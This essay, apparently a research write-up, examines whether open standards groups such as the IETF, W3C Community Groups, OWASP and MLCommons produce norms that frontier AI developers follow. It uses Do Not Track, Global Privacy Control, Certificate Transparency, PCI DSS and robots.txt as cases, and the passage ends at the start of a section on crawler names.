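# Can informal open technical communities produce safety norms that frontier AI developers follow?

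## Informal standards groups and what counts as following their rules

A technical standard sets out how to make or do something so that separate companies can do it the same way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reserves the word for documents "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", as quoted in *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from NIST, the US government's measurement agency. Much of the writing about how AI systems should behave doesn't meet that definition. It comes from informal groups, which are open to almost anyone and publish specifications (texts precise enough for two parties to implement them alike), lists of risks, and tests. These documents have no legal force. Do the companies that train the most capable models follow the ones about safety anyway, and how would an outsider know?

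On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley posted a short proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's protocols. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* suggests a change to robots.txt, the text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors may fetch. Owners could write rules for a purpose, such as AI training, as well as for a particular company's crawler. The IETF's website posts the proposal with a standard notice that anyone may submit such a draft and that this one is "not endorsed by the IETF" and has "no formal standing". A company can ignore it without breaking any rule or having to explain why.

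The other document is the penalty clause of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 101* page reproduces. The Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's substantive rules, withholding documents, supplying misleading information, and refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate. The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

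A binding regime combines a set of rules with a body that can inspect and punish. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is stronger on punishment than on inspection. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large AI developer, but the state relies on what developers publish and report, and on employees who speak up, to learn of violations. No California office has a power like the European Commission's to demand access to the model itself.

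### Four bodies and their procedures

Four bodies produce most of the informal texts at issue here, and their procedures differ a good deal.

| Body | Who may join | Who pays | How a text gets approved | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C Community Group | Anyone with a W3C account | Participants pay nothing; W3C provides the hosting | The group sets its own decision rules; its chairs publish | A Community Group report, not a W3C standard |
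| IETF | Anyone who turns up; no membership exists | The Internet Society, sponsors, meeting fees | Rough consensus in a working group, then wider review and approval by a steering group | An RFC, which may or may not be a standard |
| OWASP project | Anyone may contribute; leaders must be members | Corporate supporters, donations, membership dues | Volunteer leaders issue releases; the generative AI project also has a board with the last word | Free guidance with no formal status |
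| MLCommons | Companies, academics, public bodies and individuals; some groups are open to all | Chiefly member companies, at up to $90,000 a year | Working groups build it; companies and academics hold the votes | A consortium's benchmark, not a formal standard |

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the web's core standards through a process run by its paying members. It also lets anyone propose a Community Group. A proposal needs a name, a scope and five supporters. Staff do not formally approve proposals, but they may reject one that is frivolous, mainly commercial or likely to confuse, for instance because the proposers call their work a standard. Joining is free, and by default staff take no part beyond overseeing the programme as a whole, according to W3C's FAQ. W3C prefers copyright and patent commitments from organisations, so a person who wants to take part without such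 a commitment needs staff approval.

On 4 June 2026 Larry Lewis proposed a group to write specifications for how AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) prove who they are. The launch notice, on the page of W3C's *Agent Trust Protocol (ATP) Community Group*, lists only five supporters, including Lewis. The notice also includes a warning that W3C's hosting "does not imply endorsement". The group formed because the chairs of an older one, W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group*, had invited it to fill in the security and privacy parts of their work. That older group also started with five names, in May 2025.

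A group chooses how to make decisions, but it must publish its rules and treat participants fairly. W3C encourages consensus but does not require it. The finished report must not look like an official W3C Technical Report, and it can become a standard only if a formal W3C Working Group adopts it and takes it through the full process.

The IETF has no members. Anyone can contribute by joining a mailing list or coming to a meeting, and everyone speaks as an individual, so an engineer's opinion does not count as the employer's. *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF*, from the IETF's AIPREF Working Group, describes how a draft becomes an RFC, a document in the IETF's permanent series. (AIPREF works on preferences about AI use, and Kelley is seeking its attention.) Someone first posts an individual draft. The chairs of a working group may then ask on the mailing list whether the group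 wants to adopt it. Adoption means only that the group accepts the draft as a starting point, not that anyone agrees with its contents. The file name shows whether a draft has been adopted. Kelley's begins with "draft-kelley", whereas an adopted draft begins with "draft-ietf". When the editors think the text is ready, the chairs issue a last call within the group. An area director reviews the result, the whole IETF gets its own last call while volunteer experts check matters such as security, and the steering group decides whether the text becomes an RFC.

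Not every IETF document is a standard, even if it is published as an RFC. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft rewrite of the IETF's rules, gives Internet-Drafts "no formal status", and the IETF marks them as expired if they go unchanged for six months. Some RFCs are Informational or Experimental and are not standards of any kind. A Proposed Standard has had serious review but usually needs no working implementation, while an Internet Standard needs significant implementation and successful use. A company that announces support for "an IETF specification" could therefore mean anything from one person's draft to a protocol that has been in use for years.

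The IETF makes decisions by rough consensus. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, argues that a chair should judge this by looking at objections, not by counting heads. The group has to consider and answer each technical objection, but it does not have to give way. If it has weighed the point and judged the trade-off worth making, the chair may declare rough consensus over the objector's protest, and the objector may appeal. A hundred people in favour and five against might therefore not amount to rough consensus if nobody has answered the five. Resnick accepts that five in favour and a hundred against might be enough if the objections have been answered, and complains that IETF groups had drifted towards letting majorities win. On paper, the method gives a lone volunteer with a good argument more leverage than a vote would, but it also leaves a lot to the chair's judgement.

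IETF (2026) budgeted about $14.0 million in revenue for the year, including about $4.6 million from meetings. Its largest long-term backer is the Internet Society, a non-profit that has committed $47.1 million from 2024 to 2029, according to IETF's *ISOC extends financial support to 2029* (2024). People who attend meetings remotely can have the fee waived with no questions asked, the IETF told participants when it proposed higher fees for 2026.

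OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, works through volunteer projects. Its *Project Policy* (2021) lets any member of the public contribute and requires project meetings to be free. Each project has two to five leaders, who serve as individuals, not for an employer. The foundation approves new projects and handles all their money, but the policy sets no consensus test for the documents projects issue. OWASP's *Project Handbook* sorts projects by maturity, from Incubator, for experiments, up to Flagship.

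OWASP's generative AI project has its own governance. According to OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Project Governance*, a board approves budgets, settles disputes and makes final decisions. The sitting board and the core management team elect board members, and ordinary contributors have no vote. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) counts more than 30,000 members of its LinkedIn group, but that figure measures interest rather than participation in drafting. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Become A Sponsor* describes a "non-profit volunteer effort" that offers sponsors benefits in exchange for money. OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities* lists corporate support from $5,000 a year and advertises the chance to "Shape Industry Standards". None of this proves that sponsors write the text, but a sponsor's logo shows only that the company paid.

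MLCommons is the least informal of the four. It is a consortium that builds benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, and it has more than 125 members, according to MLCommons' *Our Members*. Under the 2025 price list in MLCommons' *Get Involved*, a for-profit company with 500 or more staff pays $90,000 a year, plus $90,000 once on joining. Smaller firms pay $18,000 for each. Academics pay nothing and can vote. Non-profits and government bodies with ten or more staff generally pay the same rates as companies and get no vote, and individuals join free if the board agrees. Members without a vote can still have influence. MLCommons' *Join Our Community* offers members access to all the working groups and influence on them, and the price list offers even non-voting observer organisations the chance to chair one. The group that writes the safety tests is much more open than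 the consortium. It has no access requirement, and MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* invites volunteers without any previous experience. Its output feeds into ISO's work on AI, though MLCommons presents its own groups as a way to contribute without entering the formal ISO process.

"Informal" can thus mean easy to join or lightly reviewed, and a group can be one without the other. The IETF is the easiest of the four to join, but it has the longest review process. A W3C Community Group is about as easy to join and can publish whatever its own rules allow.

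### Whose conduct, and which norms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties.

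The norms that informal groups offer these companies fall into five kinds, and only some of them concern severe harm. Norms on web data cover whether a developer may collect a site's pages to train a model or to answer users' questions, and they protect the interests of publishers and authors more than anyone's physical safety. Norms on application security, which OWASP works on, cover attacks on products built around a model. Tests for harmful output, which the MLCommons group works on, measure how often a model gives dangerous or abusive answers. Norms on agent identity and permissions, which the W3C groups are drafting, would let a website identify an agent and establish what it may do. The fifth kind is technical protocols for agents, which NIST's slides note sometimes originate outside the formal standards bodies.

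The last kind, the management of severe risks, has the highest stakes. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

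### Four grades of uptake

Companies can take up such norms to four different degrees, which the word "adopted" is too loose to distinguish. Suppose an informal group publishes a specification under which an AI agent must show every online shop a signed identity and must not buy anything its user has not authorised. Northmoor, an invented developer, could take up this specification to any of the four degrees.

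- *Named*: the company cites the norm. Northmoor's security page lists the specification among the "frameworks that inform our work".
- *Pledged*: the company promises to follow the norm. Northmoor's chief executive signs a public statement that all its agents will comply by June.
- *Implemented*: the company has built what the norm asks for. Northmoor releases software that attaches the identity and checks each purchase against the user's instructions, and publishes documentation for it.
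- *Verified*: outsiders have measured the behaviour. A university team sets up 200 test shops, sends Northmoor's agents through them, and finds a valid identity on 198 visits and no unauthorised purchase.

If the team had found an identity on only 90 visits, the measurement would not have earned the top grade, and Northmoor would have had a partial implementation and a broken pledge. Even the top grade doesn't show why a company behaves as it does, because the scale measures only how good the evidence of its conduct is. Northmoor might attach identities because a payment firm insists on them, and might have done so even if the informal group had never met. Showing that the specification caused the conduct requires separate evidence, such as a change in behaviour soon after publication.

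The lower grades cost little to reach, which is the main reason to separate them from the higher ones. At 2025 rates, a large company pays $180,000 for its first year of MLCommons membership. That is less than 0.04 percent of annual revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold, and most frontier developers are far bigger. An OWASP sponsorship can cost a few thousand dollars, and joining an IETF mailing list is free. Since IETF participants speak only for themselves, a draft co-written by a Google engineer does not qualify Google even for the "named" grade. Companies may also send people to monitor a text or soften it.

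A developer's promise to follow a norm counts for more than its attendance at a standards group's meetings, but it does not guarantee compliance either. When California's legislators passed Senate Bill 53, they found that the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and penalizes those that fail to follow their own.

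How close outsiders can come to "verified" depends on where the conduct takes place. A site owner can check server logs to see whether a crawler fetched a forbidden page. Anyone with access to a model can send it test questions, and anyone can build a website and watch how agents behave on it. Security practices are harder to verify because researchers can attack a product from outside but cannot see how the company handles what they find. Labs manage severe risks almost entirely internally, through tests on unreleased models and decisions about whether to release them.

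Statutes give outsiders only partial access. In California, a developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It sends its assessments of the risks from internal use to a state office in confidence, normally every three months, and these are exempt from the state's public records law. EU officials can demand access to a model, but a university team cannot. Everyone else has to rely on system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. California now also requires large frontier developers to publish their own summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments for each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part.

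## How earlier informal specifications became requirements

Companies sometimes follow a rule that nobody enforces because following it pays. Working the way other firms do can save money, and refusing can cost a company customers, access to a platform or part of its reputation. If a law backs the rule, the company also has to reckon with a fine. Write M for the yearly gain from matching others, L for the yearly loss from refusing, p for the chance of a fine in a given year, F for the size of that fine, and C for the yearly cost of following the rule. A company that thinks only about money will follow the rule when

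M + L + p × F > C

An informal specification carries no penalty for noncompliance, so p × F is zero, and M and L alone must cover the cost.

Suppose a volunteer group publishes a specification that asks AI developers to leave out of their training data any web page whose owner has objected. For Northmoor, the invented developer, following it would cost $40 million a year, mostly for licensed data to replace the missing pages. This figure and the others in the example are also invented. Complying would save Northmoor $3 million a year by letting it use the same tools and contract terms as other firms, and would keep $12 million a year in business from customers who care. These benefits total only $15 million, so Northmoor ignores the specification. A legislature then makes the same text law, with a fine of $500 million. If Northmoor puts its chance of a fine at 10 percent a year, the expected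 penalty is $50 million a year. Avoiding that penalty raises the benefits of complying to $65 million, so Northmoor complies.

Whether Northmoor does better by obeying the law depends on p, the chance of a fine, as much as on F, its size. With a 2 percent chance, the expected penalty is $10 million, and Northmoor still does better by ignoring the law. The chance has to exceed 5 percent before obeying costs less. A $20 million fine would not be enough even if Northmoor had to pay it every year.

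This model is crude. Executives rarely know p, engineers sometimes follow a rule because they think it is right, and a public fine can raise L by driving customers away. The model still helps find the cause when a rule with no legal force becomes binding in practice, because one of the terms must have changed.

### Formats and restraints

Some rules become worth following once enough others follow them. Suppose that supporting a shared file format costs a company called Northmoor $2 million and saves it $50,000 for each business partner that already uses the format. Northmoor would lose money with ten such partners and save money with more than forty. If it adopts the format, the format becomes a little more attractive to the next company. Nobody has to enforce a rule like this, because a company that departs from the format mostly hurts itself.

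A rule that asks for restraint works differently. If all of Northmoor's rivals also gave up the pages whose owners object, Northmoor would no longer fall behind them, and its cost might drop from $40 million to $30 million. But it would still be paying $30 million for benefits of $15 million, and it would do better still by breaking the rule while its rivals followed it. Even universal adoption can't sustain such a rule unless refusing to follow it becomes expensive.

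Many specifications, such as the website file robots.txt, contain both kinds of rule. They define a signal, which is a format, and assume that recipients will act on it, which is a restraint. Engineers can define the signal in a few lines of text, but that doesn't ensure that recipients act on it. Two privacy signals with very similar designs had different outcomes for this reason.

### Do Not Track

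Do Not Track was a browser setting that let people ask websites not to track them across the web. When it was on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent. The idea dates from 2009, and every major browser adopted it, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking. It also had formal backing from a W3C Working Group, which worked on the specification from 2011.

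The Do Not Track signal was easy for browser makers to support, since it meant sending one extra line. The burden of obeying it fell on advertisers and the companies that collect data for them. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), the final version of the text, covers how a browser sends the preference and how a site can report its response, but it "does not define requirements on what a recipient needs to do to comply". The group planned to define those requirements in a companion document.

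Advertisers at first agreed to honour the Do Not Track setting if the user had switched it on, through a voluntary programme run by the Digital Advertising Alliance, a group of advertising trade associations. Microsoft then decided to ship Internet Explorer 10 with the setting already on. On 9 October 2012, the alliance objected that this "does not represent user choice; it represents browser-manufacturer choice" (The Next Web, *Ad industry body says IE10's Do Not Track setting is not appropriate*, 2012). Eggerton's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track* reported that the bodies enforcing the programme would not penalise anyone for ignoring the default signal. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, called the announcement part of an industry attack on Do Not Track.

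Both sides had a point. The W3C text forbids a general-purpose browser from sending the signal unless the user has chosen it. But honoring the signal could also cost advertisers far more if a popular browser sent it by default than if only a few determined users turned it on, and the alliance faced no penalty for withdrawing.

In September 2013 it withdrew from the Working Group as well. Its representative, Mastria (2013), complained to W3C's chief executive that after two years the group had not agreed on what harm it wanted to prevent or even on what "tracking" meant. He also argued that W3C's process suited technical questions, not public policy disputes. An advertising lobby has an interest in blaming the process, but Mastria could also quote people who wanted a strong standard, among them Jonathan Mayer, who had resigned citing "the lack of a viable path to consensus". Seeking consensus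 gives the parties who stand to lose from a standard little reason to agree, because they can carry on as before while the talks continue.

The group kept going without the alliance. It eventually agreed to define tracking as, roughly, collecting data about a person's activity across separate contexts and using it outside the context where the activity took place. Its specification became a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage on the way to a standard, in August 2015. All the major browsers now sent the header, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), but few recipients acted on it, and W3C saw no sign that advertising companies or the wider industry planned to. On 17 January 2019, Jia (2019) announced for W3C that the group had closed, "as adoption has not proceeded".

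According to Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites’ Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, a California law required websites to state whether they complied with the Do Not Track signal, but did not require them to comply. Browser makers implemented Do Not Track, but the advertisers' alliance made only a conditional pledge.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is almost the same signal. Its developers introduced it in a W3C Community Group in April 2020, according to Global Privacy Control's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A browser with the setting on adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests and lets scripts on a page read the preference. The only valid value is 1, according to PPC Land, a news site about digital advertising.

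Unlike Do Not Track, which conveyed a wish, Global Privacy Control (GPC) invokes a right that Californians already had under the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 to opt out of the sale or sharing of their personal information. The Act also supplied the kind of definitions that the Do Not Track group had struggled to agree on. A business "sells" information when it transfers it for money or anything else of value, and "shares" it when it transfers it for advertising based on what people do on other companies' sites.

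GPC's legal force became clear on 24 August 2022, when California's attorney general announced a settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora. It was the first public case under the Act to end in a monetary penalty, according to Hogan Lovells' *California Attorney General settles with Sephora in first CCPA fine*. Sephora had let other companies collect data on its shoppers in return for advertising services. The attorney general treated that as a sale, and alleged that Sephora had neither disclosed it nor acted on opt-outs sent through GPC. Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The attorney general warned other businesses by letter the same day that they had to treat the signal like a click on a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link.

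GPC was still the work of a Community Group at that time. A W3C Working Group took it on only in November 2024, and W3C (2026) published it as a Working Draft, an unfinished text, on 23 April 2026, years after the state gave the specification force.

California made honouring GPC a requirement without naming it in its rules. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026), businesses must honour a signal if it comes in a format that businesses commonly use and recognise, and if the user can tell that it is meant to opt them out. The signal need not be a formal standard. Within 15 business days of receiving a valid signal, a business must stop selling and sharing data tied to that browser and, if the customer has logged in, to their account. The signal overrides the customer's settings on the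 site unless the customer freely consents afterwards. At least a dozen states now require businesses to honour such signals.

On 4 December 2026 the agency, also known as CalPrivacy (2026), proposed amendments that would explicitly name GPC and require businesses to honour the signal before loading tracking technology. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

California also regulates the browsers that send the opt-out signal. An act of October 2025 forbids any business to make a browser without an opt-out setting that is "easy for a reasonable person to locate and configure" (Counsel Stack, *California § 1798.136*, 2026). The duty starts on 1 January 2027 and covers both mobile and desktop browsers, according to CalPrivacy's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026). Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo already offered the setting. In January 2026, Czarnecki's *Intent to Prototype* (2026) proposed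 adding it to Chromium, the open-source code on which Google builds Chrome. The timing is consistent with the law having prompted the proposal but doesn't prove it.

### What the legal force changed

Researchers can test part of this conduct from outside. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) describes the basic method: a program visits each site twice, with Global Privacy Control (GPC) off and then on, and checks whether the site changes the code that tells its advertising partners about the visitor's choice. In August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement, one study found that 12 percent of sites respected the signal. Hausladen and colleagues crawled 11,708 sites and found 44 percent compliance in December 2023, 43 percent in February 2024 and 45 percent that April.

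The jump from 12 percent looks like the effect of enforcement, though part of it may come from differences in how the two studies chose their sites. The later percentages cover only sites that gave a machine-readable record of the visitor's choice. About two thirds of the sites that appeared to sell or share data gave none, and a crawler cannot detect whether those sites honored the signal. If all of them ignored it, the true rate would be closer to 15 percent.

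A site can record an opt-out correctly and still allow tracking. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, checked for this by visiting 7,896 popular websites from California internet addresses in late 2025, once as an ordinary visitor and three more times with different ways of opting out. In the GPC run, their program attached the signal to every request, including those sent directly to advertising companies. Opting out by any method only slightly reduced the loading of advertising material such as tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit to a third party. They also found that 82.7 percent of the advertisers never received the industry's standard codes for a visitor's choice, so those companies may have had no other record of the opt-out.

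Google, Microsoft and Meta are frontier developers that also run some of the largest advertising businesses involved, although the norm here concerns personal data rather than severe harm. CalMatters (2026) reported that webXray, an auditing firm run by a former Google privacy engineer, visited more than 7,000 sites with GPC on and found that Google kept tracking in 86 percent of cases, Meta in 69 percent and Microsoft in 50 percent. Meta's code did not check for the signal. Google replied that the audit misunderstood its products. Microsoft replied that it does opt such users out of sharing for personalised advertising and that some of its cookies are necessary for operations. The replies have some force because a cookie is evidence of tracking but does not prove an unlawful sale, so webXray's percentages are best read as an upper estimate of violations. But Aziz and Wilson, using a different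 method and counting only known advertisers, also found that the signal changed little.

The formula suggests why compliance with the law has so often been partial. Until January 2023, a business had 30 days to fix a violation after the state caught it, so a business that waited for a warning letter faced an expected penalty near zero. Penalties since then have been modest. Among the cases that involved ignored signals, the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million and PlayOn Sports, a youth sports media company, paid $1.1 million. The vehicle maker Polaris settled in November 2026 for $910,986, as De La Torre (2026) recounts in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*. webXray estimates that fining every site it found in breach could bring in billions of dollars, but few companies have paid anything. Hausladen and colleagues recommend going after big publishers, which tend to use the same code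 on all their sites. That would raise p for the companies whose compliance changes the most pages.

Researchers who compare the two signals mostly credit the law for the difference. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), for instance, attributes Do Not Track's failure to its reliance on self-regulation and finds that GPC compliance is improving steadily but slowly. The comparison cannot isolate the law's effect, because GPC also makes a narrower request and arrived a decade later. Some of the evidence also comes from an interested party, since GPC co-founder Sebastian Zimmeck is one of Hausladen's co-authors. His group's figures are not very flattering to GPC, though, which makes them easier to trust.

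### Certificate Transparency

Refusing to follow a specification can have serious consequences even when no law requires it. When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, which vouches for the site's identity. Any authority that the browser trusts can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority endangers every site. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a certificate for Google's domains, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran.

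Three Google engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, designed a system called Certificate Transparency to expose such certificates. The IETF published the design as RFC 6962 in June 2013 and labelled it Experimental. Each new certificate goes to several public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. The website presents the timestamps with the certificate, and the browser checks the signatures. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request.

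The logs are hard to falsify. Each log's software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each certificate, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until one remains. Altering or deleting an old entry would change this top hash, so anyone who had kept an earlier copy of it could notice. Proving that a certificate is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or around 30 for a billion certificates. An outsider can therefore check a log without trusting the company that runs it.

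The RFC did not require certificate authorities to take part. Google imposed that requirement in stages through its Chrome browser. In 2015 Chrome began requiring timestamps for extended validation certificates, which at the time earned a website a special marking in the address bar. Later that year Google found in the logs that Thawte, a brand of the authority Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission, and it required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. From the end of April 2018 Chrome's rule covered new certificates from all publicly trusted authorities, and Apple imposed a similar rule that October. Visitors to a site that breaks the rule see a full-page warning instead of the site.

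In the formula, L was very large and C was very small, because a certificate authority whose certificates fail in Chrome has almost nothing left to sell, while logging a certificate takes a few automated requests. Browsers also check compliance at every connection, which is about as close to "verified" as a norm can get.

An IETF working group began writing an improved version of Certificate Transparency in 2014 and published it as RFC 9162 in December 2021. It went through the full working-group process, but the IETF labelled it Experimental, like the earlier version. It was deployed very little, because certificate authorities, logs and browsers would all have had to switch together for a modest gain over a version that already worked. Once a format is widely used, the need for compatibility can prevent a better one from replacing it.

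Certificate Transparency is weak evidence for the power of open communities, because Google's staff wrote the specification and Google owned the browser that enforced it. The rule also put very little burden on browser makers, because certificate authorities had to do the work of complying.

### The OWASP Top 10 and payment cards

OWASP's volunteers had weaker ties to the organisations that enforced their work. In 2003 they published the first Top 10, a list of the most serious kinds of security flaw in web applications. (OWASP now writes similar lists for AI.) In December 2004 the big payment-card companies combined their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It required merchants to follow secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's when developing web software, and to prevent ten flaws that closely matched OWASP's list.

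Version 1.2 of the card standard, from 2008, required merchants to use the current version of OWASP's guide whenever it was updated. Volunteers with no authority over merchants could now change a contractual duty by revising a document on their own website. The card companies later reduced this dependence on OWASP. The 2010 version cited several other sources of good practice alongside it, and the 2022 version replaced the ten flaws with broader classes of attack.

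Contracts bind merchants to the standard. Card companies set terms for the banks that process card payments, and the banks pass those terms on to the shops. A merchant that doesn't comply can face fees from its bank and may eventually lose the ability to accept cards, which few online shops would survive. This makes the standard a de facto requirement in most places, even where no statute mentions it.

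Merchants' compliance is harder to judge. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, often by an accredited outside firm, while many small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. The results go to banks and card companies, which normally keep them private. Researchers can measure GPC compliance across thousands of sites but have no comparable way to check whether a merchant reviews its code.

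The wording of the list also limits what an assessor can check. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) separates standards that prescribe a procedure from those that set a result. Procedures are easier to audit but invite box-ticking, while results leave companies free to choose their methods but can be hard to audit and easy to game. OWASP wrote its list to raise awareness, so the list neither fully prescribes procedures nor fully sets results. A tester can look for an injection flaw by typing a database command into a web form and seeing whether the site runs it, but the 2021 edition also includes "insecure design", which OWASP conceded lies beyond most forms of testing.

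### Which conditions mattered

Five conditions recur in these histories: a party can refuse service to those who don't comply, outsiders can check compliance, the text is precise enough to test against, complying takes little money or effort, and a law or contract refers to the specification.

| Condition | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control | Certificate Transparency | OWASP Top 10 in PCI DSS |
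|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party able to refuse service | None | None, but regulators can seek penalties | Browser makers | Banks and card companies |
| Check outsiders can run | Partial | Partial: trackers are visible, later use of the data is not | Yes, at every connection | Little: assessors report privately |
| Text precise enough to test | Signal yes, duty no | Signal yes, duty defined by statute | Yes | For some flaws only |
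| Low cost to those who must comply | No | No | Yes | No |
| Legal or contractual hook | Only a duty to disclose | State privacy laws | Browser makers' terms | Card-payment contracts |
| Result | Few recipients honoured it | Required, and often ignored | Required, and nearly always followed | Required, with compliance mostly hidden |

The list omits formal status because it did not help in these cases. Do Not Track failed even though it had a Working Group. GPC gained legal force as a Community Group text, and Certificate Transparency became compulsory while its specification was still classed as experimental.

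A hook of some sort is the only condition that all three successes share. GPC had no gatekeeper, compliance with PCI DSS is expensive, and the OWASP list was too loose to test in full. The hook also varied. Schiff observes that voluntary standards can become de facto mandatory once a law refers to them, but Certificate Transparency needed only a browser maker's policy. In each success, somebody could make refusal worse than compliance and chose to do so. Do Not Track never had such a party. Having one seems necessary for any rule of restraint, and this follows almost directly from the formula.

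The other conditions seem to affect how well companies obey a rule once it binds them. Companies nearly always comply when compliance is cheap and a machine checks it each time. They comply less consistently with GPC, where compliance reduces advertising revenue and violations seldom lead to fines.

Requirements are harder to enforce on frontier developers than they were on certificate authorities and small merchants, because several of these developers control the platforms used for enforcement. Google could discipline certificate authorities because it controlled Chrome, and it is hard to name a private company with the same power over Google. Customers, cloud providers or payment firms might have that power over a developer with no browser or operating system of its own.

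The list of conditions is also biased, because it rests mainly on specifications that became requirements. Studying only successes shows which features they share, but not how often failures have the same features. An older privacy specification, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), illustrates the problem. W3C published it as a full standard in 2002 so that websites could describe their data practices in code that browsers could read. It had a gatekeeper of a sort, since Microsoft's Internet Explorer by default blocked many third-party cookies that arrived without a suitable P3P code. The browser could check that a code was present but not whether it was accurate, and many sites sent codes that did not match their practices. Google sent a sentence stating that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer let the cookies through.

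P3P had a precise format and a party able to refuse service, and it was easy to appear compliant, but it still failed. A list of conditions drawn only from GPC, Certificate Transparency and PCI DSS might have predicted that it would succeed. To make a more reliable list, a researcher would have to take every specification that informal groups published in a given year, record which conditions each one met at the outset, and follow them all, including the hundreds that are now forgotten.

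## robots.txt and how AI crawlers treat it

In early 1994 Martijn Koster wrote to WWW-Talk, a mailing list for people building the early web, about crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically. He saw no use in arguing over whether they were good or bad, and proposed that each site keep a text file listing the areas crawlers should avoid. According to *Robots.txt*, a 2024 press article, almost everyone concerned had accepted the idea by that summer, though no standards body had approved it. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) turned the convention into RFC 9309, a Proposed Standard, 28 years after it began. The document started as an individual draft, without a working group, and three of its four authors worked for Google.

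Search engines lost little by following the file at first, because Koster recommended it for large archives, scripts that generate huge numbers of pages, and temporary material. In the formula's terms, C was close to zero. C is higher for a company training a model, because many website owners now want to withhold the articles and pictures that make good training data. Owners also get less in return for admitting crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI agents for access to websites, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults. Participants clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 percent when it did not, though Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

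Whether AI developers obey robots.txt shows how they treat a voluntary rule when outsiders can watch them, although the rule protects publishers and does nothing about dangerous model behaviour.

### How a crawler reads the file

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more user-agent lines, which name crawlers, and continues with rules that allow or disallow paths on the site. An invented newspaper might publish this one:

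```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

GPTBot and ClaudeBot collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic, and OAI-SearchBot collects pages for OpenAI's search service. Suppose GPTBot is about to request the page /archive/free/floods.html. It looks for groups that carry its name, ignoring case, and finds the middle one. It then compares the start of the path with each rule in that group. Both rules match, "/archive/" on nine characters and "/archive/free/" on fourteen. The longest match wins regardless of the order of the rules, so GPTBot may fetch the page. It may not fetch /archive/2019/floods.html, which matches only the shorter rule. If an allow rule and a disallow rule have matches of the same length, the crawler should follow the allow rule.

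The group marked with a star applies only to crawlers that have no group of their own. GPTBot has its own group, so it may fetch everything under /drafts/, which the newspaper probably did not intend. A site owner who adds a special rule for one AI crawler can accidentally exempt it from all the general rules.

Koster and colleagues also specified what a crawler should do when it cannot get the file. If the server returns an error in the 400s, such as "not found" or "forbidden", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the error is in the 500s, which signals a server fault, the crawler must stay away from the whole site. A firewall that answers crawlers' requests for robots.txt with "forbidden" therefore gives them full permission under the standard. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, requested the file from 600 start-ups' websites and received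 this kind of refusal from seven.

Under RFC 9309, a crawler that successfully downloads robots.txt "MUST" follow the rules it can parse. But the RFC's introduction says crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler has to follow them to conform to the RFC, but companies don't have to conform.

### Crawler names

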